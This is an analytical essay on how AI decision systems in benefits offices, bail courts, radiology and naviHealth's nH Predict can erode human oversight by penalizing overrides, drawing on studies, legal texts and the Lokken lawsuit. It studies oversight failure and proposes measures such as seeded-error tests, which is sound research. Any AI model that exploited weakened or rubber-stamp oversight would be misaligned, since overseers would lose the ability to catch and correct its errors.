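# How deploying an AI decision-maker filters out the people who would object to it

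## The claim and its five premises

Organizations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people often keep staff who can overrule it. In a public office that pays unemployment benefits, for example, a system might compare each application with the office's records and recommend granting or refusing the money. One of 100 human reviewers would then confirm or change the recommendation. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance, which gives examples for the EU's AI Act, describes nearly the same set-up, in which a system recommends unemployment-benefit decisions to a case handler. The Commission classes this use as "high-risk", which brings extra legal duties, including human oversight.

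The claim is that giving a system this much authority tends to reduce the number of reviewers who would object to it. The office dismisses them or moves them to other work, or they resign, or they stay and stop objecting. The office may still have 100 reviewers, each able to overrule the system, but they do so less and less, even when it is wrong. If the claim is right, an office could meet every formal requirement for human oversight while its reviewers provide very little.

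The system in the office is an *AI decision-maker*, which means its output settles a case, either outright or unless a person changes it. The definition covers large language models, statistical risk scores and hand-written lists of rules, and much of the field evidence comes from the latter two, older kinds. An *override* is a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's recommendation in a single case, and the *override rate* is the share of cases that staff override. An *objector* is a person who would dispute the system's decisions, or its use, if they thought it wrong. A reviewer who confirms every recommendation for a year because every one was sound may therefore still be an objector, but the office's records would not show it.

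### Formal and practical authority

The reviewers have the right to decide, but they may not control the decision in practice. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model a subordinate proposes a project and a superior may reject it. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise that probability by putting in more effort. A superior who knows the facts picks the project she likes best. One who doesn't know them does better to approve an informed subordinate's proposal, since choosing a project herself without the facts could turn out worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e, even though the superior keeps the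 right to decide. Overload and urgency both lower E, which makes this more likely for a given e.

In the benefits office, the reviewer has the superior's role and the system has the subordinate's. A reviewer with a long queue and little time for each file has a low E and will approve most of what the system sends up, which may be sensible for the reviewer. The model fits this case only loosely, because a reviewer also has a manager, who isn't in this part of the model and whose wishes will matter a good deal later.

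*Practical authority* is the share of outcomes a system actually determines, regardless of who has the formal power to decide. The override rate does not measure it directly. If reviewers judged every file on its merits and happened to agree with the system each time, the override rate would be zero, but the system would have no practical authority because the outcomes would have been the same without it.

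The EU's Court of Justice had to draw this line in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that supplies credit scores to banks. The banks made the lending decisions, but a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court. The court therefore treated the score itself as an automated decision wherever the bank draws strongly on it.

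Green (2022) points out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that an agency can easily get around laws restricting only "solely" automated decisions by having a person rubber-stamp the output. Some policymakers ask for "meaningful" human input instead, but none of the policies Green reviewed defined the word. The UK data-protection regulator has since become more specific. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, its updated guidance asks for a human who has real authority, understands the basis of the output, and can challenge or override it.

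A reviewer can have an override button and still lack that authority. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference. Its examples include a broken stop button and a workplace that by default takes no account of what the person does. In the benefits office, that would be a supervisor who reads each override and always restores the recommendation.

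### Overriding, refusing and reporting

A reviewer who thinks the system is wrong about one applicant can override it in that case. One who thinks the system is unfit for the job can refuse to use it, and either work each file from scratch or ask for other duties. One who thinks the system has a fault, such as misreading the earnings of seasonal workers, can report it to a manager, the vendor, a regulator or a newspaper.

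The three objections differ in their consequences and in the knowledge they require. An override changes one outcome and takes the office a little time. Refusal calls into question a purchase that somebody senior approved. A fault report may have the most serious consequences for the office, because it casts doubt on cases already closed. A reviewer can justify an override from one file, but a fault usually shows up only across many files, and a single reviewer may never see enough of them.

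*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) splits oversight into layers that roughly match these kinds of objection. In its hospital example, a radiologist corrects the output for one patient in real time. The same radiologist can report a pattern of errors to those who monitor the whole system, and a clinical lead can suspend its use for some conditions. One person may hold several of these roles. An organization that tolerates overrides may still be hostile to reports, so evidence about one kind of objection doesn't carry over to the others.

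EU law also treats them separately. In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, *Article 14* requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able, "in any particular situation", to leave it unused or to disregard, override or reverse its output. That covers an override and a refusal in one case, but it is hard to read as a standing permission to do the whole job without the tool. Faults fall under *Article 26*, which obliges the organization using the system to suspend it, and to inform the provider and the authorities, once the organization has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Because that duty rests on the organization, a reviewer's report has its effect only if somebody higher up acts on it. Neither article binds the benefits office yet, because amendments postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses of this type, according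 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

A separate EU law protects whistleblowers from *retaliation*, a penalty imposed on someone because they reported a problem. The Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* explains that this protection extends to reports of AI Act infringements from 2 August 2026. It probably doesn't cover a reviewer whose manager marks them down for overriding the AI too often, because that reviewer has not reported an infringement.

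### Filtering, silence and deference

*Filtering* is a fall in the share of objectors among the staff, through dismissal, departure, reassignment or hiring. The share can fall without anyone losing a job over a disagreement, if reviewers leave at the usual pace and the office replaces them with people who say in interviews that they are comfortable with automated tools. Filtering can also happen without bad intent. Aghion and Tirole remark in a footnote that a superior can bring subordinates' interests closer to her own through recruitment, training and the design of careers, all of which are ordinary management. *Sidelining* is a related process in which the office keeps an objector employed but without a say in the decisions concerned. The official count of human overseers may still include a sidelined reviewer.

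In cases of silence and deference, the same people stay but act differently. *Silence* means seeing a problem and not raising it. *Deference* means accepting the system's output without judging the case independently. Retraining reviewers to trust the system also belongs in this group, because nobody has left.

A manager may find it hard to tell a silent reviewer from a deferring one, because both click "confirm" on a bad recommendation. Sterz and colleagues hold that effective oversight requires the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A silent reviewer has the knowledge but no longer has the right intentions. For example, Sterz and colleagues describe how people who have to file a report after each override, and who doubt they could explain themselves well, may let an output stand. A deferring reviewer lacks the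 knowledge. This can result from too little time or from automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. A confidential reporting line might lead a silent reviewer to share doubts, but it does not help when a reviewer never formed any.

All of these changes lower the override rate, and so does an improvement in the system. A little algebra shows why the rate alone can't separate them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people's work with AI, treats checking as signal detection, the standard theory of how people pick out a signal from noise. It needs two quantities. The hit rate H is the share of wrong items that the checker corrects, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right items that the checker wrongly changes.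 If a fraction p of the benefits system's recommendations are wrong, then

override rate = p × H + (1 − p) × F.

A better system has a smaller p, which lowers the override rate as long as reviewers change wrong recommendations more readily than right ones. When objectors leave or go quiet, H falls, and usually F does too, so the office sees the same decline on its dashboard. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that falling disagreement with AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, may reflect growing acquiescence rather than better output.

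One of their remedies is to plant known errors and see whether people catch them. In the benefits office, this *seeded-error test* would mix cases with known wrong recommendations in with the real ones to estimate H directly. The office would also need some known right recommendations, because a reviewer who overrode everything would catch every planted error. Even a good test wouldn't show what caused the result. To detect filtering, the office would have to track individual reviewers. If each reviewer who stays catches as many errors as before but the average for the whole staff falls, the fall comes from a change in who is on the staff.

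### The five premises and what would falsify them

Written out as an argument, the claim has five premises:

1. Disagreeing with the system costs a person more than agreeing with it.
2. The people who bear that cost leave, or the organization removes them or does not hire others like them.
3. Those who stay speak up less, or notice less.
4. Some of the lost objections were informative, meaning that they were right more often than the decisions they disputed.
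5. The losses accumulate faster than the organization repairs them.

Filtering in the strict sense requires premise 2. The broader conclusion, that oversight weakens over time, requires premises 4 and 5, plus either 2 or 3. Premise 1 supplies a motive, but the broader conclusion could hold without it, since people may defer out of habit even where nobody penalizes disagreement.

**The cost of disagreeing.** Signal detection theory gives this premise a precise form. A reviewer who wants the best expected result should override only when the evidence of an error passes a threshold, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* sets at

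[Pr(right) / Pr(wrong)] × (value of leaving a right output alone + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a correction + cost of a miss).

The first factor rises as the system improves, so a conscientious reviewer should override a better system less readily. Suppose every override, whether correct or mistaken, also carries a personal penalty k. This adds k to the numerator of the second fraction and subtracts k from its denominator, which raises the threshold. Once k is as large as the original denominator, no evidence is strong enough to make overriding worthwhile for that reviewer. Premise 1 states that k is greater than zero. It would be false if reviewers who override often ended up with the same ratings, pay, workload and standing as equally accurate colleagues who seldom do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes it a design principle that overriding should not harm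 a reviewer's career where the employer measures throughput, the number of cases a person completes. k could also be negative. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) examines workers' concern for how their reliance on AI looks to evaluators who can see it. If confirming every recommendation makes a reviewer look lazy or easy to replace, the penalty falls on agreeing instead.

**Who leaves and who arrives.** Premise 2 would be false if objectors left the office at the same rate as everyone else and new recruits were as ready to dispute the system as the people they replaced. Reviewers quit benefits offices for many reasons, so the relevant comparison is with colleagues in the same office, or with a similar office that has no such system. Job cuts alone are little evidence of filtering. If the office halved its staff by lottery, it would probably lose about half its objectors, which may well be bad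 for oversight, but their expected share of the staff would stay the same.

Premise 3 is that the remaining staff come to notice fewer errors and to raise fewer of the faults they do notice. Either half could be false on its own. A researcher could test the premise by following the same reviewers from before the system's arrival. If they still catch as many planted errors and raise as many of the faults they see, the premise is false. Planted errors test noticing, provided the reviewers can respond without penalty. To test speaking up, the researcher would compare what reviewers disclose in confidence with what they put on the record.

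**Quality of the lost objections.** When a case has only two possible outcomes, grant or refuse, and one correct answer, either the reviewer or the system is right whenever they disagree. An objector's overrides are then informative if they are right more than half the time. Independent re-examination of disputed files could show that they weren't, and premise 4 would then be false. This is a real possibility, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that people who oversee AI can overcorrect until they are systematically biased against its outputs. An office that lost only reviewers like that would make better decisions afterwards. The re-examination should measure the quality of the objections that disappeared, which may differ from the average quality of all objections. Fault reports need a separate test, since one true report can be worth more than a great many correct overrides.

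**Loss against repair.** Offices also repair oversight by hiring, retraining and auditing, and applicants who appeal expose errors from outside. Premise 5 would be false if the share of errors that reviewers catch (H) recovered after each dip, or if it dropped once when the system arrived and then held steady. The outcome depends on whether oversight is lost faster than it is repaired. Premise 5 can hold even if the system improves. The share of all cases in which a wrong recommendation gets past the reviewers is p × (1 − H), which can shrink while H declines if the system's error rate (p) falls fast enough. Applicants would be better off in the meantime, but the reviewers would be no better at catching the errors that remain.

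## What it costs a person to overrule the system

Premise 1 holds that disagreeing with the system leaves a person worse off than agreeing with it. The algebra in the previous section applied a penalty k to every override, including the correct ones, but real penalties are often narrower. For example, a reviewer may have to explain why they overruled the system only if they turn out to be wrong. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents an economic model of this narrower penalty.

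### A penalty for being wrong against advice

Their main example is a judge who either releases a defendant before trial or keeps the defendant in jail. Jailing someone who would have behaved well has a cost, c₁. Releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses a court date has a cost, c₂. If the risk of a bad outcome is p, releasing costs p × c₂ on average and jailing costs (1 − p) × c₁. The judge should therefore release when

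p ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

If the two costs are 1 and 4, she should release anyone whose risk is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

Suppose an algorithm now recommends "detain". The recommendation may contain new information, and McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the judge takes it into account correctly, so p already includes it. They then add a personal penalty, Δ, which the judge bears only if she releases the defendant against the recommendation and the release goes badly. Her threshold becomes

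p ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

A penalty of 5 lowers the risk above which the judge jails a defendant from 20% to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. For a defendant with a risk of 15%, the average loss to the public is 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 if she releases him and 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 if she jails him, so she believes release is better. But the penalty raises her own average loss from releasing him to 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, so she jails him. She does the same with everyone between 10% and 20%, against her own view of what is best, and the court's records show her agreeing with the algorithm.

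This kind of penalty never prevents every override. A judge who is certain that a defendant is harmless will release him however large Δ is, because she sees no chance of incurring the penalty. The penalty matters most in uncertain cases. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if it is large and the algorithm has much less information than the judge, she can make worse decisions with a recommendation than without one.

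They also consider a flat penalty, d, on every departure from the recommendation, which is closer to the k of the previous section. The threshold is then (c₁ − d) / (c₁ + c₂). A flat penalty of only 0.5 lowers it to 10%, as does a penalty of 5 on failed releases alone. Once d exceeds 1, the judge jails even people she knows to be harmless. An employer that gives its staff targets for following an algorithm's output, as the care-management company naviHealth did, probably imposes a penalty of this sort.

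Audits, lawsuits and public anger could all produce the penalty, but McLaughlin and Spiess also derive it from loss aversion, in which a loss weighs λ times as much as an equal gain. If the judge treats the recommended choice as her starting point, doing worse than the algorithm feels like a loss. The penalty Δ is then (λ − 1) × c₂, so a λ of 2.25 gives the value of 5 used above. A manager's promise never to punish an override would not remove this part of the penalty.

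McLaughlin and Spiess expect people to be penalized more for some mistaken overrides than for others. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test against the algorithm's advice is unlikely to face a malpractice suit, but one who skips a necessary test might. In the benefits office, the riskier override is to pay an applicant whom the system would refuse, because an auditor may later find that the payment was wrong. Refusing an eligible applicant is less risky because the applicant may give up. If so, reviewers would correct fewer of the system's wrongful refusals than of its wrongful grants.

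The model assumes that the judge and the algorithm's designers agree on how bad each mistake is. If they disagree, the pressure to conform may improve decisions by the designers' standards. Kentucky's legislature was in roughly the designers' position in 2011, when it wanted the state's judges to set bail more leniently.

### Bail in Kentucky

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. The system, far simpler than today's AI, was a 12-question points checklist that predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Court officers phoned judges with the resulting risk level (low, moderate or high). From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. The scoring stayed the same, so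 Albright could separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction.

To override the system, a judge formally only had to give the officer a reason, and "flight risk" was enough. Even so, judges' decisions changed quickly. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail, initially 31%, rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases.

Albright then looked at the cut-off between moderate risk, a score of 13, and high risk, a score of 14. After the law, being just below the line raised a defendant's chance of a lenient decision by 12.7 percentage points. Before the law, the effect was already 6.5 points, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high". The effect therefore grew by 6.2 points, or about 40% of the 16% base rate. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated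 that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases before the law, and adjusting for the rest gave an effect of 30–40% for marginal cases.

The recommendation seems to have done more than inform judges, because it changed their decisions even though it followed mechanically from a risk level that most of them already used. Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a checklist to see that these defendants were low-risk, yet lenient decisions for them also rose by about 15 points.

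Albright's suggested explanation is that the recommendation reduced judges' liability. Lenient mistakes are visible but harsh ones are not, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have turned up for trial (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). After June 2011, a judge whose released defendant committed a crime could partly blame the legislature. In the worked example, if sharing the blame halves the judge's loss from a failed release from 4 to 2, the threshold for release rises from 20% to 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. The recommendation reduces her loss from agreeing, whereas the penalty Δ increases her loss from overriding. She compares the two, so both push her towards the recommendation.

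The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Court records show what judges decided but not why, and some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy. Albright words the claim more cautiously in the abstract for the Minneapolis Fed, which refers only to a change in "the cost of certain decisions". The paper also includes some anecdotes. Judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal over a low bail for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

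The pressure to agree was also far from overwhelming, since judges still overrode the recommendation in about half the cases it covered (31% plus 15 points is 46%). The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* calculates that full compliance would have raised the release rate for these defendants by 37 points, but it rose by only 4 points. Judges seem to have still found it easy to override in the cautious direction. US immigration officers behaved similarly with software that recommended release or detention. *Risk Assessment as Policy* (Hausman, 2024) reports that they overrode well over half of its release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations.

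### Judges before an election

If judges follow an algorithm to protect themselves, the same judge should follow it more closely when a mistake would hurt her more. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, tested this with American bail judges who had to win competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow a risk algorithm's recommendation to detain, and shortly afterwards they went back to normal. Rates of pretrial misconduct changed little, so the extra detentions seem to have prevented few crimes or missed court dates.

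In their online appendix, Angelova and colleagues list 38,953 hearings before 55 judges from November 2016 to July 2019. Over the whole period, the judges released 67% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, so they were used to overruling it. The quick return to normal suggests that the judges facing an election had not lost their ability or willingness to disagree, but that for a few months they had a reason not to act on their disagreement.

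Only 17 of the judges faced reelection. A judge worried about voters might detain more high-risk defendants even without an algorithm, so the fear of overruling the system is hard to separate from the fear of releasing the wrong person. Decisions also did not necessarily get worse, since the same economists found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

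### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagreed

Doctors have to worry about juries. In 2025 the radiology researcher Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in the journal NEJM AI on how jurors might treat a radiologist who overrules AI. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that 1,334 US adults took part. They read about two radiologists whose patients were harmed, one after a missed brain bleed and the other after a missed chest abnormality, and decided, as jurors would, whether the radiologist was liable.

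Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports the results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned its error rate | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

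A fifth group read that the AI had found the bleed and also learned the AI's error rate. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that knowing the error rate made jurors less harsh towards radiologists who had disagreed with the AI.

Agreeing with the AI gained people about 6 points compared with using no AI, while disagreeing with it lost them about 18. Most of the gap was therefore a penalty for disagreeing rather than protection for agreeing.

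In the vignettes where the radiologist disagreed with the AI, the AI was right, because there were only two possible findings and the radiologist's was wrong. The experiment therefore measures something close to Δ, the extra penalty for a mistake made against advice. It does not cover the radiologist who ignores a false alarm and spares a patient needless treatment, and who would rarely end up in court. A radiologist who is nearly always right when she overrules the AI has little to fear from the penalty, at least if she knows how good she is.

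### How people judge someone who followed a wrong AI

The consequences of overruling a system also have to be weighed against those of following it when it is wrong. The 50% in the table is one measure of the latter, although it concerns a missed finding, not a false alarm. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) examined both choices in a treatment decision. The study recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults and analyzed the answers of the 1,356 who passed its checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

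Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added German adults and German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. The average ratings, arranged by the dose that the doctor actually gave, were:

| Who rated the doctor | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
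|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (Tobia and colleagues) | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Whenever the AI agreed with the doctor, its advice was wrong for the patient. Every group still rated that doctor higher on average than one who gave the same dose against the AI's advice, though the difference was too small to mean much among German adults judging the unusual dose. Following a wrong AI therefore seems to damage a doctor's reputation less than rejecting a correct one.

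The advantage for US adults was 1.22 points in the first experiment, whichever dose the doctor gave, and 0.42 in the second. People may have become less impressed by medical AI between the two, but the researchers also changed the wording of the question and the survey company, so the trend is uncertain.

The doctor knows the AI's advice when she decides, so her choice is between accepting and rejecting it. When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups in the later experiment thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. When it recommended the unusual dose, accepting and rejecting were rated about equally reasonable. So the legal pressure to agree is strongest when the AI recommends ordinary practice. These ratings also assume that the patient was harmed. Tobia and colleagues note that a physician who is confident the advice would hurt the patient should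 still reject it, because avoiding the harm matters more than having a good defense afterwards.

### When agreeing looks bad

Unlike jurors and voters, who usually take an interest only after something has gone wrong, a manager watches all the time and may wonder why a reviewer who always agrees with the system is needed. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows how this worry can lead reviewers to override the system too often.

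In the model, workers forecast whether an event will happen. Half are more accurate than the algorithm (high-skill) and half are less accurate (low-skill). Each worker knows which group they belong to, but the manager does not. The manager sees the algorithm's forecast, the worker's forecast and eventually the outcome. Forecasts would be most accurate if low-skill workers copied the algorithm and high-skill workers trusted themselves. But then the manager would take any override as proof of high skill, and low-skill workers would start overriding too. They end up overriding just often enough that it helps their reputation no more than copying would.

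In Weitzner's numerical example, low-skill workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and high-skill workers 62%. When low-skill workers' own forecasts differ from the algorithm's, they follow the algorithm only about 1.5% of the time. The workforce is then right 58.5% of the time on average, which is worse than the algorithm alone and below the 61% it would reach if everyone used the algorithm sensibly. Low-skill workers defer more as the algorithm improves, but never completely.

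Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, found a similar reluctance in an experiment where nobody's job was at stake. The 220 participants sorted 50 blurred images into categories. After each answer, they saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it. At the end, everyone had a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus, which depended only on accuracy. Half of them knew in advance that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer. They switched in 4.5 percentage points fewer rounds than the other participants, who switched in 44%, and their final accuracy was 2.7 points lower. In an exploratory analysis, the effect came almost entirely from non-white participants.

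Both results are evidence against premise 1 in its general form, because they describe conditions in which k is negative. But they give little reason to be reassured about oversight. In Weitzner's example, the office would record plenty of overrides, but many would replace a better forecast with a worse one to protect somebody's job. In the previous section's terms, the false-alarm rate F would rise along with the hit rate H.

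Which force is stronger probably depends on who is judging and what they can see. The manager in Weitzner's paper cares only about accuracy and always finds out who was right. A manager in the benefits office may have argued for buying the system, and will seldom learn that a refused applicant was eligible. That manager may take an override as a sign that the reviewer is slow or stubborn, so the reviewer is again penalized for disagreeing. Weitzner suggests hiding the algorithm's output from the manager so that nobody can infer anything from an override, but acknowledges that the data scientists who maintain the algorithm will want to compare its forecasts with the workers'.

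### Ways to lower the cost

McLaughlin and Spiess propose that an algorithm should sometimes give no recommendation. If it gave none for defendants whose risk it estimated at about 20%, the judge in the worked example would have no advice to contradict and would go back to her own threshold. In one of their examples without a penalty, the best design divides cases equally between "release", "detain" and no advice. When a failed release against advice carries a penalty, the designer should recommend "detain" less often.

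The proposal is harder to apply when the judge sees a risk score, because she will read a high score as advice to detain. The designer then has to hide the score itself, which also hides some useful information. McLaughlin and Spiess show in another example that hiding a narrow band of middle scores still does more good than harm. These results are theoretical and assume that judges face no penalty when the algorithm gives no advice. The proposal also doesn't help when the algorithm is wrong with high confidence, which is when the office most needs somebody to object.

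When a radiologist and the AI had both missed a brain bleed, telling mock jurors how often the AI's all-clear results are wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from 50% to about a third. According to Brown University's account, Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think of AI as infallible and become more forgiving once they know it isn't. But this disclosure helped a radiologist who had agreed with the AI. A radiologist deciding whether to disagree has to compare the legal risks of both choices, and disclosure narrows the gap only if it gives more help to radiologists who disagreed than to those who agreed. To affect her decision, she must also expect a court to hear the error rates.

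**Recording a human judgment first.** In 2026 Bernstein's group published a follow-up in Nature Health, using the same missed brain bleed and an AI that had correctly flagged the scan. Some participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that she had looked at it first without the AI and then with it. The study's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when she had looked twice. The second figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment.

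The design does not show whether jurors were impressed by the second reading or by the first having come before the AI's result. Two readings also take more of a radiologist's time. But Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists who are afraid to contradict the AI send patients for unnecessary scans and tests, which makes health care more expensive for everyone.

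Recording a person's first judgment may have a second benefit, since McLaughlin and Spiess cite experiments in which people followed an algorithm less closely if they had to form a provisional view before seeing its advice. But the record also shows every time a person changed their answer to match the AI's. Almog's participants also gave an answer before seeing the AI's, and those who expected somebody to look at the record turned down good advice. A hospital could perhaps avoid this problem by keeping first readings available for legal disputes but out of performance reviews.

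## Dismissal, departure, hiring and retraining

The penalties described so far change how people decide, but they change who is on the staff only if people lose their jobs or leave because of them, or if new hires are less inclined to argue. Premise 2 is that this happens. No published study appears to have tested it directly by identifying objectors when a system arrives and counting how many still have their jobs later. The evidence comes from one well-documented company, a few employers' descriptions of their own policies, and older research on why people join and leave organizations.

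### The targets at naviHealth

naviHealth manages the care of patients who move from a hospital to a nursing home for rehabilitation. It works for insurers that sell Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought it in May 2020.

Its system, nH Predict, is a statistical prediction tool, not a language model. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health-news outlet STAT, investigated it in a series based on internal documents and interviews with former staff. nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of 6 million earlier patients. It then estimates, among other things, how many days the patient will spend in the nursing home and the discharge date. The estimate reflects how long similar patients stayed, and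 some of them may have gone home early because they ran out of money. A patient who is sicker than the average in that group is likely to need more time than the estimate gives.

Case managers, who are mostly nurses and therapists, run the algorithm and collect the medical records. They either press for more days or recommend ending payment. A physician at naviHealth makes the final decision to refuse payment.

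In 2021, case managers in at least two states complained internally that physicians were cutting off patients they had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Former employees also told Ross and Herman that managers demanded explanations when staff departed from the algorithm, and that managers questioned whether those who did so repeatedly needed retraining.

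The company then set targets for the total number of days a case manager's patients stayed. In 2022, the total was to be within 3% of nH Predict's projection, and in 2023 the company cut the limit to 1%. One case manager had 27 patients, and nH Predict gave one of them 17 days. If all 27 had the same estimate, the total would be 459 days, and the 1% target would allow 4.6 extra days, compared with 13.8 under the earlier limit. One patient who needed another week would put her over the 1% target unless another patient left early.

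The flat penalty k applies to every override, but here the case manager can add a few extra days without penalty before each further extension counts against her. The 2023 total also included patients who soon went back to the hospital, so a patient who got worse could leave more days for the others.

Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Ross and Herman name only one dismissed case manager, an occupational therapist called Amber Lynch. She said naviHealth fired her in the spring of 2023 for missing her performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing paperwork late, which she blamed on her caseload. The company had first put her on a performance plan and given her chances to improve.

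So even this dismissal had two stated reasons, and some of the objections behind it may have been weaker than others. Lynch described a 78-year-old man who could not yet climb the stairs in his home after knee surgery. She felt terrible about pushing for his discharge, but she also said Medicare's rules didn't seem to support a longer stay.

UnitedHealth told the reporters that naviHealth did not use a tool to deny care or give employees incentives to deny it. It said physicians make all refusals under Medicare's criteria. It also said the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that supervisors looked into the reasons for a miss. The company accepts that the target existed. The dispute is about how strictly managers enforced it, and the evidence on that is mostly what former employees remember.

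naviHealth probably did not enforce the target automatically. An internal presentation showed a group of case managers meeting the target early in 2023 and drifting above it by the summer, and nobody alleges that the company dismissed them all. Ross and Herman also spoke to a current employee who thought some of the company's rules were plainly wrong, so at least some objectors had stayed.

### Where the Lokken lawsuit stands

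Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, in a case known as Lokken after one of the patients. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) states that employees who deviate from nH Predict "are disciplined and terminated". The complaint doesn't independently confirm the firings, because one of the two passages that mention them cites STAT and the other opens with "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but can't yet prove.

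The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate also comes from the complaint. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, explains that this is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all refusals could be much lower. The plaintiffs also claim that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but the study they cite covers a different kind of insurance. Potter reports that about 12% of the requests for advance approval that Medicare Advantage plans refused in 2023 were appealed, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

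In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group said that naviHealth has about 2,000 case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, and that they may approve care but not refuse it. It said that only naviHealth's roughly 122 physicians can refuse care, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. Case managers, by its account, use the tool to plan for a patient's discharge and to help set the next review date. UnitedHealth also offered documents to show that the physicians' pay doesn't depend on how many requests they approve or deny, and argued that the case managers' performance targets were therefore irrelevant.

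That argument leaves out how a case reaches a physician. UnitedHealth itself says that a case manager either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a physician. If a target makes case managers less willing to approve longer stays, more patients face a possible refusal, even if the physician is impartial.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) called the case managers' records "directly relevant" and required UnitedHealth to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on how the managers were evaluated, paid and disciplined. The court left for later in the case the central dispute of whether nH Predict is used to decide coverage.

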